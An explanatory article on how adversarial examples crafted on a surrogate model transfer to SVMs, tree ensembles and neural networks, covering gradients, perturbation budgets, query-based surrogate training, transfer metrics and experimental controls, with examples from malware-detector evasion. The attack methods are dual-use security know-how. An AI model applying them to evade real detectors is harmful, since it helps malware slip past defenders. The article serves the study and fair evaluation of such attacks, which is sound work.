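# How support vector machines, random forests and neural networks respond to transferred adversarial examples

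## The three classifier families and the transfer attack

A classifier is a program that learns from correctly labeled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the numerals 0 to 9. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. An adversarial example made on one model often fools another, sometimes even when the two use different learning methods. Researchers call this effect transfer, and an attack that relies on it a transfer attack. Because of transfer, an attacker does not always need access to the target classifier.

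Whether an adversarial example transfers depends partly on the kind of model it was crafted on and the kind it is used against. A classifier family is all the models that one learning method builds, and the families compared most often are support vector machines (SVMs), tree ensembles and neural networks. Their decision boundaries have quite different shapes, and they differ in how easily an attacker can find a direction that leads across the boundary.

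### From an input to a label

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, called features and written x. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so x holds 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. For a PDF file, the features might be counts of the keywords in its code. The input is a point in a space with one axis per feature, and training divides that space into regions assigned to different classes. The surface between the regions is the decision boundary.

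Most classifiers first compute a continuous score, g(x), and then assign a label by comparing that score with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper from 2013, describes a malware detector that labels a file legitimate if its score is below zero and malicious otherwise. The score changes gradually as the input changes, but the label changes only when the score crosses the threshold.

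A linear SVM computes the score g(x) = w·x + b. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b, and the sign of the result gives the label. For example, with three features, weights w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −1, the input x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) scores 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3, which puts it in the positive class. The boundary, where the score is zero, is flat. It is a line with two features, a plane with three and a hyperplane with more.

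Many hyperplanes may separate the same training data. The SVM chooses the one with the widest margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest training points on either side. Those nearest points, called support vectors, alone determine the boundary's position. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to data that no hyperplane can separate. It adds a penalty for each training point inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and a constant C sets the weight of the penalty. To classify ten digits, one common scheme trains ten linear SVMs, each to separate one digit from all the others, and picks the digit whose SVM gives the highest score.

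A kernel SVM scores an input by comparing it with the support vectors. In the notation of *Support Vector Machines*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, the score is Σ yᵢαᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b. The sum runs over the support vectors xᵢ, each with a class yᵢ (+1 or −1) and a weight αᵢ from training, and the kernel K measures how similar each one is to the input x. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, K = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), the similarity is 1 when x coincides with a support vector and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the constant γ. Each support vector therefore shifts the scores of nearby inputs towards its own class, and the resulting boundary is smooth and can curve. When γ and C are both large, the boundary can bend around single training points. Cortes and Vapnik describe the same model as a flat boundary in a space of many more dimensions, into which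 the kernel implicitly maps the data.

A decision tree classifies an input with a chain of tests rather than a weighted sum. Each test compares one feature with a threshold (is this pixel brighter than 0.45?), and the outcomes lead from the root to a leaf that holds a class. Because each test uses a single feature, it splits the input space at a right angle to that feature's axis. The resulting regions are boxes, so the boundary between classes is stepped.

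A single tree tends to fit noise in its training data. A random forest trains many trees, each on a random draw of the examples and with a random choice of features at each split, and takes their vote. The trees make different errors, some of which cancel out. The original design counted votes, but scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods* describes a forest that averages the trees' class probabilities instead. Gradient-boosted trees are trained one after another. Each new tree corrects the remaining error in the sum of the earlier trees, and the final score is the sum of them all. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* recommends boosted trees particularly for tabular data, such as loan records. Combining trees in either way makes the axis-parallel steps finer but does not remove them.

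Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds constants b, and applies a nonlinear function, without which the whole network would be a single linear function. A common choice is max(0, Wx + b), which turns negative values into zero. A network built this way is still linear inside any region where the same units stay at zero, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at angles. A large network has enough pieces to approximate almost any shape. Networks that use the S-shaped sigmoid function have smoothly curved boundaries instead, although Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that practitioners tune even these to stay mostly in their nearly linear range.

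### Which models have a usable gradient

The gradient of the score gives, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases slightly. An attacker who has it knows which features to change and in which direction. For a linear SVM, the gradient is w at every point. In the example with w = (2, −1, 1), the attacker can lower the score by reducing the first and third features and raising the second. Changing the first feature has twice the effect of changing either of the others by the same amount.

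| Model | Shape of the boundary | Gradient of the score with respect to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Flat | w, the same everywhere |
| Kernel SVM (RBF) | Smooth and curved | −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ) |
| Random forest | Axis-parallel steps | Zero inside each box, undefined at the thresholds |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Axis-parallel steps | Zero inside each box, undefined at the thresholds |
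| Neural network with max(0, ·) units | Piecewise linear | From the chain rule, layer by layer; constant within each linear piece |

Like a neural network, an SVM computes a differentiable score, and only the final label jumps from one class to another. Biggio and colleagues wrote out the gradients for linear, polynomial and RBF SVMs in 2013. SVMs are still often said to have no gradient, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) lists them as non-differentiable, alongside decision trees. Yet the paper's own attack on a linear SVM subtracts ε·w/‖w‖ from the input, which is a step straight down the gradient of the score. The classification matters because the paper reports that transfer between models of the same family is stronger for differentiable models than for non-differentiable ones. That pattern no longer describes its results if SVMs are counted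 as differentiable.

An SVM trains on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)), which is zero for any point outside the margin on its correct side. The gradient of the loss is also zero there, so it gives an attacker no direction in which to move the point. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem by using the score g(x) directly, setting the attacker's loss to −y·g(x).

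Gradient-based attacks don't work directly on trees. A tree's score is constant inside each box of the input space, so the gradient there is zero and a small change to the input usually changes nothing. Averaging a thousand trees gives another step function. Gradient boosting has the same problem, because its "gradient" is the slope of the training loss with respect to the model's output, not the input. An attacker can still search the branches for a nearby leaf with a different class or, as Demontis and colleagues point out, attack a differentiable surrogate and hope the adversarial examples transfer.

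A gradient can also exist but be too small to be much use to an attack. In a network with a sigmoid output g, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by g(1 − g). When g is 0.999, that factor is about 0.001, so an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient hardly moves.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for images with changes too small to notice. The attacker replaces an input x with x′ = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of work on images, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues add the condition that x′ should still resemble a valid input to a human. In malware detection, the condition is instead that the modified file must still do its harm, since it doesn't have to look valid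 to a human.

Researchers make "slightly" precise by setting a perturbation budget ε, the largest size of δ that the attacker may use. Three measures of size are common. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x′, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature.

In the earlier linear SVM example, where the input has a score of 0.3, the perturbation δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, to −0.1, and flips the label. Its ℓ1 norm is 0.3, its ℓ2 norm is √0.03 ≈ 0.17, and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.1. The perturbation (−0.2, 0, 0) also lowers the score by 0.4, but measures 0.2 in all three norms. The first perturbation, which changes every feature, is therefore smaller under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, while the second, which changes only one, is smaller under ℓ1. An attacker limited by the ℓ∞ norm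 will tend to produce dense changes, and one limited by the ℓ1 norm will tend to produce sparse ones. On images, Demontis and colleagues compare dense changes to a slight blurring and sparse ones to salt-and-pepper noise.

The norms of a perturbation can differ widely when there are many features. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST. If all 784 pixels move by 0.25, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 7 and an ℓ1 norm of 196. In a demonstration on the same digits, Biggio and colleagues set an ℓ1 budget of 5,000 grey levels in total, which is about 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale, or a tenth of that ℓ1 norm. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the number of features.

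Goodfellow and colleagues also showed why small changes are enough. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, moving every feature by ε in the unfavourable direction shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with n, even though the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, each pixel shifts the score by about 0.005 on average, and all of them together shift it by about 3.9.

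Besides the budget, the type of input limits what the attacker can change. Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. Objects are easy to add to a PDF file but hard to remove without corrupting the file, so Biggio and colleagues let their attacker increase keyword counts but never reduce them.

### The transfer attack step by step

In a direct (white-box) attack, the attacker knows the target completely and computes the perturbation on it. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot access the target, so they compute the perturbation on a substitute model of their own, called the surrogate.

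Demontis and colleagues divide what an attacker can know into four parts: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm (with the objective it minimises), and the trained parameters. In a direct attack, the attacker knows all four. Their black-box attacker knows only the features and cannot send the target any inputs. Others use "black-box" more loosely. Wiyatno and colleagues include attackers who can observe the target's outputs, and Papernot and colleagues let the attacker obtain the target's label for any input. The limited-knowledge attacker of Biggio and colleagues knows the type of classifier as well as the features, which is a considerable advantage when testing how well attacks transfer between types. Results under these different assumptions are not directly comparable, even where the papers use the same term.

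Next the attacker trains the surrogate, either on collected data or on the target's outputs. In the first method, the attacker collects correctly labeled data of the same kind as the target's training data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, says this attacker "relies somewhat on luck", because the surrogate's training doesn't involve the particular target. In the second, the attacker sends inputs to the target and trains the surrogate on the labels it returns. The surrogate then learns to imitate the target's decision boundary, including its mistakes, and the attacker can improve the odds of success with more effort.

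The attacker then crafts adversarial examples on the surrogate, whose parameters and gradients are fully visible. Typical methods are FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient, and PGD, which takes many small steps within the perturbation budget. Examples that go well past the surrogate's decision boundary are more likely to transfer, because the target's boundary is in a slightly different place.

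Finally, the attacker submits the examples to the target. The transfer rate is the share that fool it, although papers differ in which examples they include.

Two perturbations that work equally well on the surrogate can differ in whether they transfer. In a toy example, the surrogate is the linear SVM from before and the target is a tree with a single test, which assigns the positive class when the first feature exceeds 0.45. The original input has a value of 0.6 for that feature, and both models classify it as positive. The sparse perturbation lowers the feature to 0.4, which fools the tree too. The dense perturbation lowers it only to 0.5, so the tree still classifies the input correctly.

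### Where the idea came from

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the current interest in neural networks; Wiyatno and colleagues mention an early case study on a spam filter. The transfer attack appears in roughly its present form in the 2013 work of Biggio and colleagues on PDF malware. They took 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, trained linear SVMs, RBF SVMs and small neural networks on half of them at a time, and set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear SVM almost always got a malicious file past it by adding five to ten keywords. Usually the attacker added the keyword with the largest weight repeatedly, as expected from an attack with an ℓ1 budget on a flat boundary.

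In the next experiment, the attacker had no access to the trained model but could train a surrogate of the same type on just 100 files labelled by the target. The attack succeeded only slightly less often. The target's labels were not essential, because the target classified nearly all of those files correctly and the true labels gave similar results.

The same experiment gave an early sign that comparisons between families can mislead. The neural networks looked much more robust than the SVMs, mostly because the attack failed to find a path. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' score, where the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the malicious file towards the features of known harmless ones, the attack could continue and evaded the networks far more often. A follow-up chapter, *Security Evaluation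 of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), again argued that a surrogate is enough to reliably evade kernel SVMs.

Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer while studying what neural networks learn. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They then searched for the smallest perturbations that fooled one of the networks on every test image. Of the examples made on the smaller of the first two networks, 26.2% fooled the larger one and 5.9% fooled the network trained on the other half. The 5.9% is modest, given that random noise of about the same size caused 2.4% errors in that network. But these minimal perturbations had only just crossed the decision boundary. When the researchers enlarged them by about half, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise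 of the enlarged size still caused fewer than 3% errors. So the perturbations contained something that networks with different training data had in common, and its effect was clearer when the perturbations were larger. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, which made it quick to produce adversarial examples in large numbers, and proposed that transfer results from the nearly linear behaviour of networks.

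### Transfer within a family and across families

Nearly all of this early evidence concerns transfer within a family, where the surrogate and the target use the same learning method. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (2017), for example, the attacker trains an RBF SVM on data similar to the target's, finds a change to a test image that fools this SVM, and applies the same change against somebody else's RBF SVM. In transfer across families, the methods differ, as when an attacker makes examples on a neural network and submits them to a random forest. Papernot and colleagues, who were the first to measure both kinds systematically over a range of methods, call them intra-technique and cross-technique transferability.

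We would expect transfer to be easier within a family, because two models of the same form, trained on similar data, should end up with similar boundaries. But the family is only a rough guide to this. A linear SVM and an RBF SVM with a large γ belong to the same family, yet the linear SVM's boundary is flat, while the RBF SVM's may wrap tightly around individual training points. In that respect, the linear SVM is more like a neural network with no hidden layer, whose boundaries are also flat. Neural networks also vary a great deal among themselves. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reviews dozens of methods for improving transfer between them, which are needed because adversarial examples tend to overfit the network they were made on. All of that work is about within-family transfer, so we can learn little about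 SVMs or trees from a large part of the literature.

Cross-family transfer matters more to an attacker who does not know what kind of model the target is. If it works, the attacker can choose whichever surrogate is easiest to train and differentiate, and a defender gains little by keeping the learning method secret. An attacker with a differentiable surrogate could also attack tree ensembles, which have no useful gradients of their own.

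## How transfer between families is measured

A transfer rate applies to one surrogate, one target, one attack and one budget. To compare families, researchers test many pairs of models and put the results in a matrix, usually with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target. In the matrices of Demontis and colleagues, the cell in the linear SVM row and the random forest column gives the forest's error rate on adversarial examples crafted against the SVM.

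### Reading the matrix

Each row of the matrix shows how well examples made on one surrogate transfer to the various targets, and each column shows how often examples from the various surrogates fool one target. The matrix need not be symmetric. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 neural networks for images, found that examples made on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, while examples made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. A high value in one cell can come from a good surrogate or a weak target, and the rest of the row and column are needed to tell which.

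The diagonal of a transfer matrix has two meanings in the literature. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests adversarial examples on the same model used to make them, so its diagonal shows the direct attack. In the matrices of Demontis and colleagues, each diagonal cell pairs two models that share a learning method and its settings but have different training data. That diagonal shows transfer within a family, and the cells outside it include transfer across families.

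A row's average in a transfer table can be distorted if it includes the surrogate, the model on which the examples were made, because that result measures a direct attack rather than transfer. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on thirteen models and defences, including ResNet-50 itself. The average success rate was 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM, a version with many small steps. However, I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, while FGSM did so only 49.2% of the time. With ResNet-50 excluded, the averages are 28.7% for FGSM and 21.7% for I-FGSM.

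Some matrices also lack rows for certain surrogate models. Demontis and colleagues used gradient-based attacks, so random forests appear in their matrices only as targets. Their results can show how easily other models' examples fool a forest, but not how well a forest's examples would fool other models.

### What counts as a success

Papers fill the cells with different quantities under similar names. An invented example shows how far these can diverge. A target model sorts 1,000 test inputs into two classes and gets 880 right. After a transfer attack, it gets 400 wrong, including 110 it had already misclassified, so the attack caused 290 new errors. It also accidentally corrected 10 old ones. On the surrogate, the attack succeeded for 700 of the 880 inputs, and those 700 include 250 of the 290 new errors.

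| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed predictions | (290 + 10) / 1,000 | 30% |
| Total error on attacked inputs | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| New errors among inputs the target first got right | 290 / 880 | 33% |
| New errors among examples that fooled the surrogate | 250 / 700 | 36% |
| Target success divided by surrogate success | (290 / 880) / (700 / 880) | 0.41 |

Counting changed predictions requires no true labels, but it treats the 10 accidental corrections as successes. With more than two classes, it also includes changes from one wrong label to another.

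Total error is the error rate the target's owner would see under attack, which equals 100% minus the robust accuracy. But it includes errors the attack did not cause. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a malware study, reports a success rate of 18.9% for FGSM at its smallest budget, against a random forest that misclassified 11.8% of the files before any attack. Existing errors may also explain a result in the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues. Switching from I-FGSM to a stronger variant raised the error of VGG-16 from 36.5% to 84.7%, but that of an adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial examples so that it resists them) only from 39.7% to 43.6%. If that network misclassifies many of the images without an attack, most of the error in its column is not due to transfer. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues print each target's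 error without an attack beside the matrix.

Counting only new errors solves this problem, and it can reverse the ranking of two targets. Suppose a second target classifies 960 of 1,000 inputs correctly before the attack and misclassifies 360 after it, including 35 that it had already misclassified. Its total error is 36%, lower than the first target's 40%. But it now misclassifies 325 of the 960 inputs it originally got right, or 34%, which is slightly worse than the first target's 33%.

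Another way to remove old errors is to attack only inputs that every model classifies correctly. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) uses 100 such images for five networks, on the grounds that transfer means little between models that get the original image wrong. Total error and new errors are then the same number. The price is that the hardest inputs drop out, so the results describe the easier ones. (The same paper reports the share of examples that the target still classifies *correctly*, so in its tables a low number means strong transfer.)

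The fourth measure in the table is the probability that an example that works on the surrogate also works on the target. Gu and colleagues call this the fooling rate and describe it as the most popular measure of transfer between neural networks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines it more strictly, as a conditional probability. It counts only cases where both models classify the original input correctly and the example fools the surrogate, and the rate is the share of those in which the example also fools the target. The alternative is a joint probability, the share of all inputs that both models classify correctly and whose adversarial examples fool both models. In the worked example, this is 250 of 1,000, or 25%. The joint probability falls whenever either model is less accurate or the attack on the surrogate is weaker, even if the examples that fool the surrogate transfer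 just as well.

Conditioning on surrogate success also has drawbacks. An attack that fools the surrogate on only ten inputs can have a transfer rate of 90% and still be useless. The fooling rate also leaves out the 40 new errors on inputs where the surrogate was not fooled, even though these are useful to an attacker. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* instead divides by all the examples made on the surrogate, including those that failed to fool it.

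The ratio in the last row can exceed 1 because its numerator includes those 40 inputs, so it isn't a share. Alevcan and colleagues call it the transferability score and compute it from total errors. Their published figures imply a surrogate error of about 66% at every budget and for both attacks, so their score only rescales the target's error.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the *target*. This helps when some targets are harder to fool than others, even by direct attack. Examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B network fooled a similarly trained ResNet-50 7.0% of the time and a ConvNeXt-B 2.2% of the time, a threefold difference. But direct attacks on these two targets succeeded only 32.2% and 14.2% of the time, so the normalised rates are much closer, at 0.22 and 0.15.

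All of these measures depend only on the final label, so they don't count adversarial examples that nearly change it. In their theoretical work, Demontis and colleagues instead define transferability as the target's loss on the adversarial example, which rises even when the label stays the same. But losses are hard to compare between an SVM and a forest, so researchers comparing families nearly always count errors.

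### Controls for a fair comparison

A difference between two cells may come from the models, the attack, the data or chance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, describes several controls that help separate these causes. A comparison across families needs a few more controls.

Every cell has to use the same budget, measured in the same norm and on features with the same scale. Otherwise, one surrogate may look better only because its examples contain larger changes. A single budget is rarely enough, because almost no examples transfer when the budget is tiny and almost all do when it is huge. The checklist recommends plotting the success rate against increasing budgets until the attack always succeeds. Demontis and colleagues give matrices for handwritten digits at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 2 and 5.

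Adding random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation shows how often the target fails when the disturbance is not adversarial. In the invented example, noise flips 60 of the 880 correct answers, or 7%, so most of the 33% comes from the perturbation's direction rather than its size. The control should use one random draw per input, or an average over several. The checklist also suggests trying more than 10,000 draws per input to see whether any works, but that is a brute-force attack and an unfair comparison for an attacker who submits each example once.

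A direct attack on the target provides a baseline for judging a transfer attack. A transfer attack that succeeds 10% of the time is nearly as effective as a direct attack that succeeds 12% of the time, but much less effective than one that always succeeds. The direct attack should do better than the transfer attack, since it uses strictly more information about the target. When it does worse, the usual explanation is that the target's gradients were misleading, and the target is weaker than the direct attack suggests. This baseline is harder to obtain for tree ensembles, because they need a different kind of direct attack. Demontis and colleagues leave forests out of their direct-attack results.

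Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack, should be similar across the models, which limits the effect of errors they make even without an attack. Differences in accuracy can also affect transfer itself. According to earlier work that *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* cites, the decision boundaries of two models become more alike as both become more accurate, which raises transfer between them. A poorly trained SVM might therefore resist examples from a neural network simply because it has learned less of the task.

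Neither model should have seen the test inputs during training. A forest of deep trees can fit its training data almost perfectly, so the results of attacks on those points would be a poor guide to results on new ones. The surrogate and the target also need separate training data, because models trained on the same data can learn the same chance patterns, and a real attacker seldom has the defender's training set. Demontis and colleagues trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on another 5,900, then attacked 1,000 digits used for neither. They repeated everything ten times with different splits. Repetition matters most for models whose decision boundaries change between training runs, which is common with neural networks and decision trees.

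Finally, each family should be tested with sensible settings, preferably more than one set. Demontis and colleagues trained two versions of every model with similar accuracy, such as linear SVMs with C = 0.01 and C = 100, and forests with a maximum depth of 8 and with no depth limit. With only one version of each, a reader could mistake the effect of a setting for a property of the family. The attack's settings can also change success rates by an order of magnitude, according to the checklist.

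### Maximum-confidence and minimum-distance examples

One of these choices deserves separate treatment because it changes what the whole matrix measures. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the surrogate err, and stops there. A maximum-confidence attack uses the whole budget to make the surrogate as wrong as possible:

- minimum distance: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the surrogate misclassifying x + δ;
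- maximum confidence: maximise the surrogate's loss at x + δ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The linear SVM from the previous section, with weights w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −1, gave the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) a score of 0.3. Let this be the surrogate, and let the target have the same weights but b = −0.8, so that it scores the input at 0.5. The length of w is √6 ≈ 2.45, so a step of ℓ2 length r directly against the gradient lowers both scores by 2.45r. The minimum-distance example uses a step of just over 0.12, which takes the surrogate's score barely below zero but leaves the target's at about 0.2, so the target still classifies the example correctly. A maximum-confidence example with a budget of 0.25 lowers both scores by 0.61, to −0.31 and −0.11, so both models misclassify it.

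The first example does not transfer, even though the adversarial direction is identical for both models. Minimum-distance examples mostly test whether two boundaries coincide, whereas maximum-confidence examples test whether the same direction harms both models. Demontis and colleagues use maximum-confidence examples because these generally transfer better.

Minimum-distance attacks also break the rule of equal budgets, because the size of each perturbation depends on the surrogate. For one digit, Demontis and colleagues needed an ℓ2 change of 1.7 to evade a linear SVM with strong regularisation (a training penalty that keeps the model simple) but only 0.45 to evade one with weak regularisation. A matrix of minimum-distance examples would give the first SVM an advantage as a surrogate partly because its perturbations are larger. The success rate on the surrogate is uninformative, since it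 should always be 100% when distance is unlimited. The checklist advises reporting the mean or median distance instead.

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation, but has a parameter κ that sets how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of commercial image-recognition services, sets κ to zero and acknowledges that an attacker might prefer a larger value. This allows a fair comparison with attacks that have no such parameter, but it probably understates the threat to the targets.

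Adversarial examples that fool the surrogate with more confidence do not necessarily transfer better, because an attack can exploit quirks that only the surrogate has. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, I-FGSM fooled its surrogate about twice as often as FGSM did, but it fooled VGG-16 less often, at 36.5% against 54.6%.

### Generous and strict protocols

The most common test of transfer between image networks allows an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range per pixel, and counts any wrong label as a success. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that this overstates transfer, because a change that large may damage the image enough to confuse many models even if they share no weakness. They also question the common practice of attributing transfer to similar architecture, meaning the layout of a network's layers.

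Their study covers only neural networks, so its numbers do not apply to SVMs or forests. They used 500 inputs that all the compared models classified correctly before the attack, and made the test harder in several ways. Their main setting reduces the budget to 4/255. Another keeps 16/255 but requires a targeted attack, in which the target model must give one particular wrong label. The table shows the average success of examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 against three networks with other architectures, for plain PGD and for OPS, the strongest of the seven attacks they tried.

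| Setting | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| One chosen label, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| One chosen label, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The attacks still worked at the smaller budget, where OPS fooled its own surrogate 96.4% of the time when any wrong label counted as a success.

The drop from 71.9% to 14.3% shows how much the reported figure depends on the budget. It is weaker evidence that the lost 58 points came only from image damage, because a smaller budget also weakens genuine transfer. The PGD perturbations had the same limit of 16/255 but rarely fooled the other networks, so size alone cannot explain the success of OPS. The targeted results are stronger evidence of genuine transfer, since general damage is unlikely to push an image into one chosen class.

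To test the role of architecture, Wang, Zheng and colleagues paired an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD examples made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and the success rate in the other direction was 5.6%. None of the seven attacks exceeded 6.4% in either direction. Two models can have the same architecture and still share few weaknesses, so a model's family does not by itself explain transfer.

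The choice of surrogate can matter as much as the budget. At 16/255, the success rate of plain PGD against ordinary networks rose from 6.2% to an average of 78.5% when the surrogate was an adversarially trained Swin-B. Common tests can therefore also understate the danger if they use only ordinary surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models attack and defence as a game to estimate the effect. When the attacker could also choose a defended surrogate, the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and 2.15 times as large on the bigger ImageNet.

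### A small experiment to reproduce

*Transferability of Evasion Attacks*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML, includes a complete experiment across families that runs on an ordinary computer. The data are artificial points with two features, grouped into three clusters, one for each class. The surrogate is a linear SVM, and the six targets are another linear SVM, an RBF SVM, logistic regression (a linear model that outputs probabilities), a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree and a random forest.

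The design includes many of the controls above. The surrogate and the targets learn from separate sets of 1,000 points, and the attack uses 250 new points. Cross-validation selects every model's settings by testing candidates on held-out parts of the training data. Clean accuracy is nearly equal across the targets, with errors of 1.2% for the tree and the forest and 0.4% for the other four. The attack is a maximum-confidence attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 on features scaled from 0 to 1. After the attack, the targets' total error averages 65.87%, which SecML presents as evidence of how vulnerable the models are to transfer.

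That average is a weak measure of how the families differ, because the attack pushes every point towards the same class. About a third of the points already belong to that class and stay correctly classified, so the error cannot exceed about 67%. The attack nearly reaches that limit, which leaves little room for the six targets to differ, whatever their families.

The budget of 0.4 is also very large, since the cluster centres are only about 0.45 to 0.5 apart on the scaled axes. A change of that size can move a point most of the way from one centre to another, and a classifier that then changes its prediction is arguably correct.

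Both problems are easy to fix in the published code. Setting `y_target` to `None` lets the attack move points towards any wrong class, so every point can be misclassified. Lowering the budget, `dmax`, in steps from 0.4 towards zero produces a curve for each target model, and any difference between the families should show up at the intermediate values. Random shifts of the same length would provide the missing noise control.

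## How the surrogate is trained and attacked

Training a surrogate works much the same way for every classifier family, but the method for crafting adversarial examples on it differs. Attacks on neural networks and SVMs can use the model's gradient, while attacks on trees have to search for thresholds to cross.

### Similar data or the target's own labels

An attacker who trains the surrogate on similar data never contacts the target, so the defender has nothing to detect. However, the attacker needs enough data, all correctly labelled. An attacker who queries the target for labels can start with a small number of unlabelled inputs, but the queries may cost money, reach a quota or reveal the attack.

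Training a surrogate on the target's answers also calls for different settings from training it on true labels. When Biggio and colleagues trained SVM surrogates on a malware detector's answers, they set C to 100, which penalises training errors heavily. In ordinary training, this risks fitting mislabelled points, but a surrogate trained on the target's answers should fit every answer, including the wrong ones.

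### Training on queried labels

Papernot and colleagues extended an earlier query method for neural networks so that it works with other families and needs far fewer queries. For handwritten digits, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Take 100 images from the MNIST test set and ask the target for their labels.
2. Train a surrogate on the labelled images.
3. For every image x in the set, create a new image x + λ·sign(∇f_y(x)). Here f_y is the surrogate's score for the class y that the target assigned, and λ = 0.1 is the step size.
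4. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the set and return to step 2.

The new images show how the target behaves in the directions that most affect the surrogate's score. They can do this without being adversarial or even looking like good digits. But the set doubles in every round, so ten rounds take 102,400 queries.

Papernot and colleagues made two changes to the basic method. The first reverses the sign of λ every three rounds. A positive λ raises the surrogate's score for the assigned class, and a negative λ lowers it, which moves the image towards the decision boundary. The second limits the number of queries. After three normal rounds, the attacker extends only 400 randomly chosen images per round instead of the whole set, which reduces the total for ten rounds to 3,600 queries.

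The table shows the percentage of test digits on which the surrogate and the target gave the same label after nine rounds. Each column is a different target, trained on 50,000 digits.

| Surrogate and method | Network | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, basic | 78.0 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 62.8 | 81.8 |
| Network, alternating steps | 89.3 | 89.2 | 83.8 | 61.1 | 85.7 |
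| Network, both changes | 82.9 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 48.6 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression, basic | 64.9 | 72.0 | 71.6 | 38.4 | 70.7 |
| Logistic regression, alternating steps | 69.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 34.1 | 71.0 |
| Logistic regression, both changes | 67.9 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 41.9 | 70.9 |

With both changes, a network surrogate matched 77% to 83% of each target's labels, except for the decision tree, where it matched 49%. A logistic regression surrogate matched nearly as many labels as the network on the two linear targets, but clearly fewer on the rest. It takes less computation to train, though, and reached its final match rate after only four rounds, or 1,600 queries.

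Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree was hard to imitate because it isn't differentiable, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the nearest-neighbour classifier isn't differentiable either and the network matched 82% of its labels. The way the method adds points may be part of the problem. Step 3 shifts almost every pixel by 0.1, which can carry an image across several of the tree's thresholds at once, so it may be hard to tell from the resulting labels where each threshold lies. The two changes also reduced the network's agreement with the tree, which had been 63% with the basic method.

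For linear SVM surrogates, Papernot and colleagues replaced step 3 with a short move against the weight vector of the assigned class. The results were unusually uneven. The SVM surrogate matched 80% of an SVM target's labels, but only 12% of the labels from a neural network or logistic regression, where guessing among the ten classes would match about 10%.

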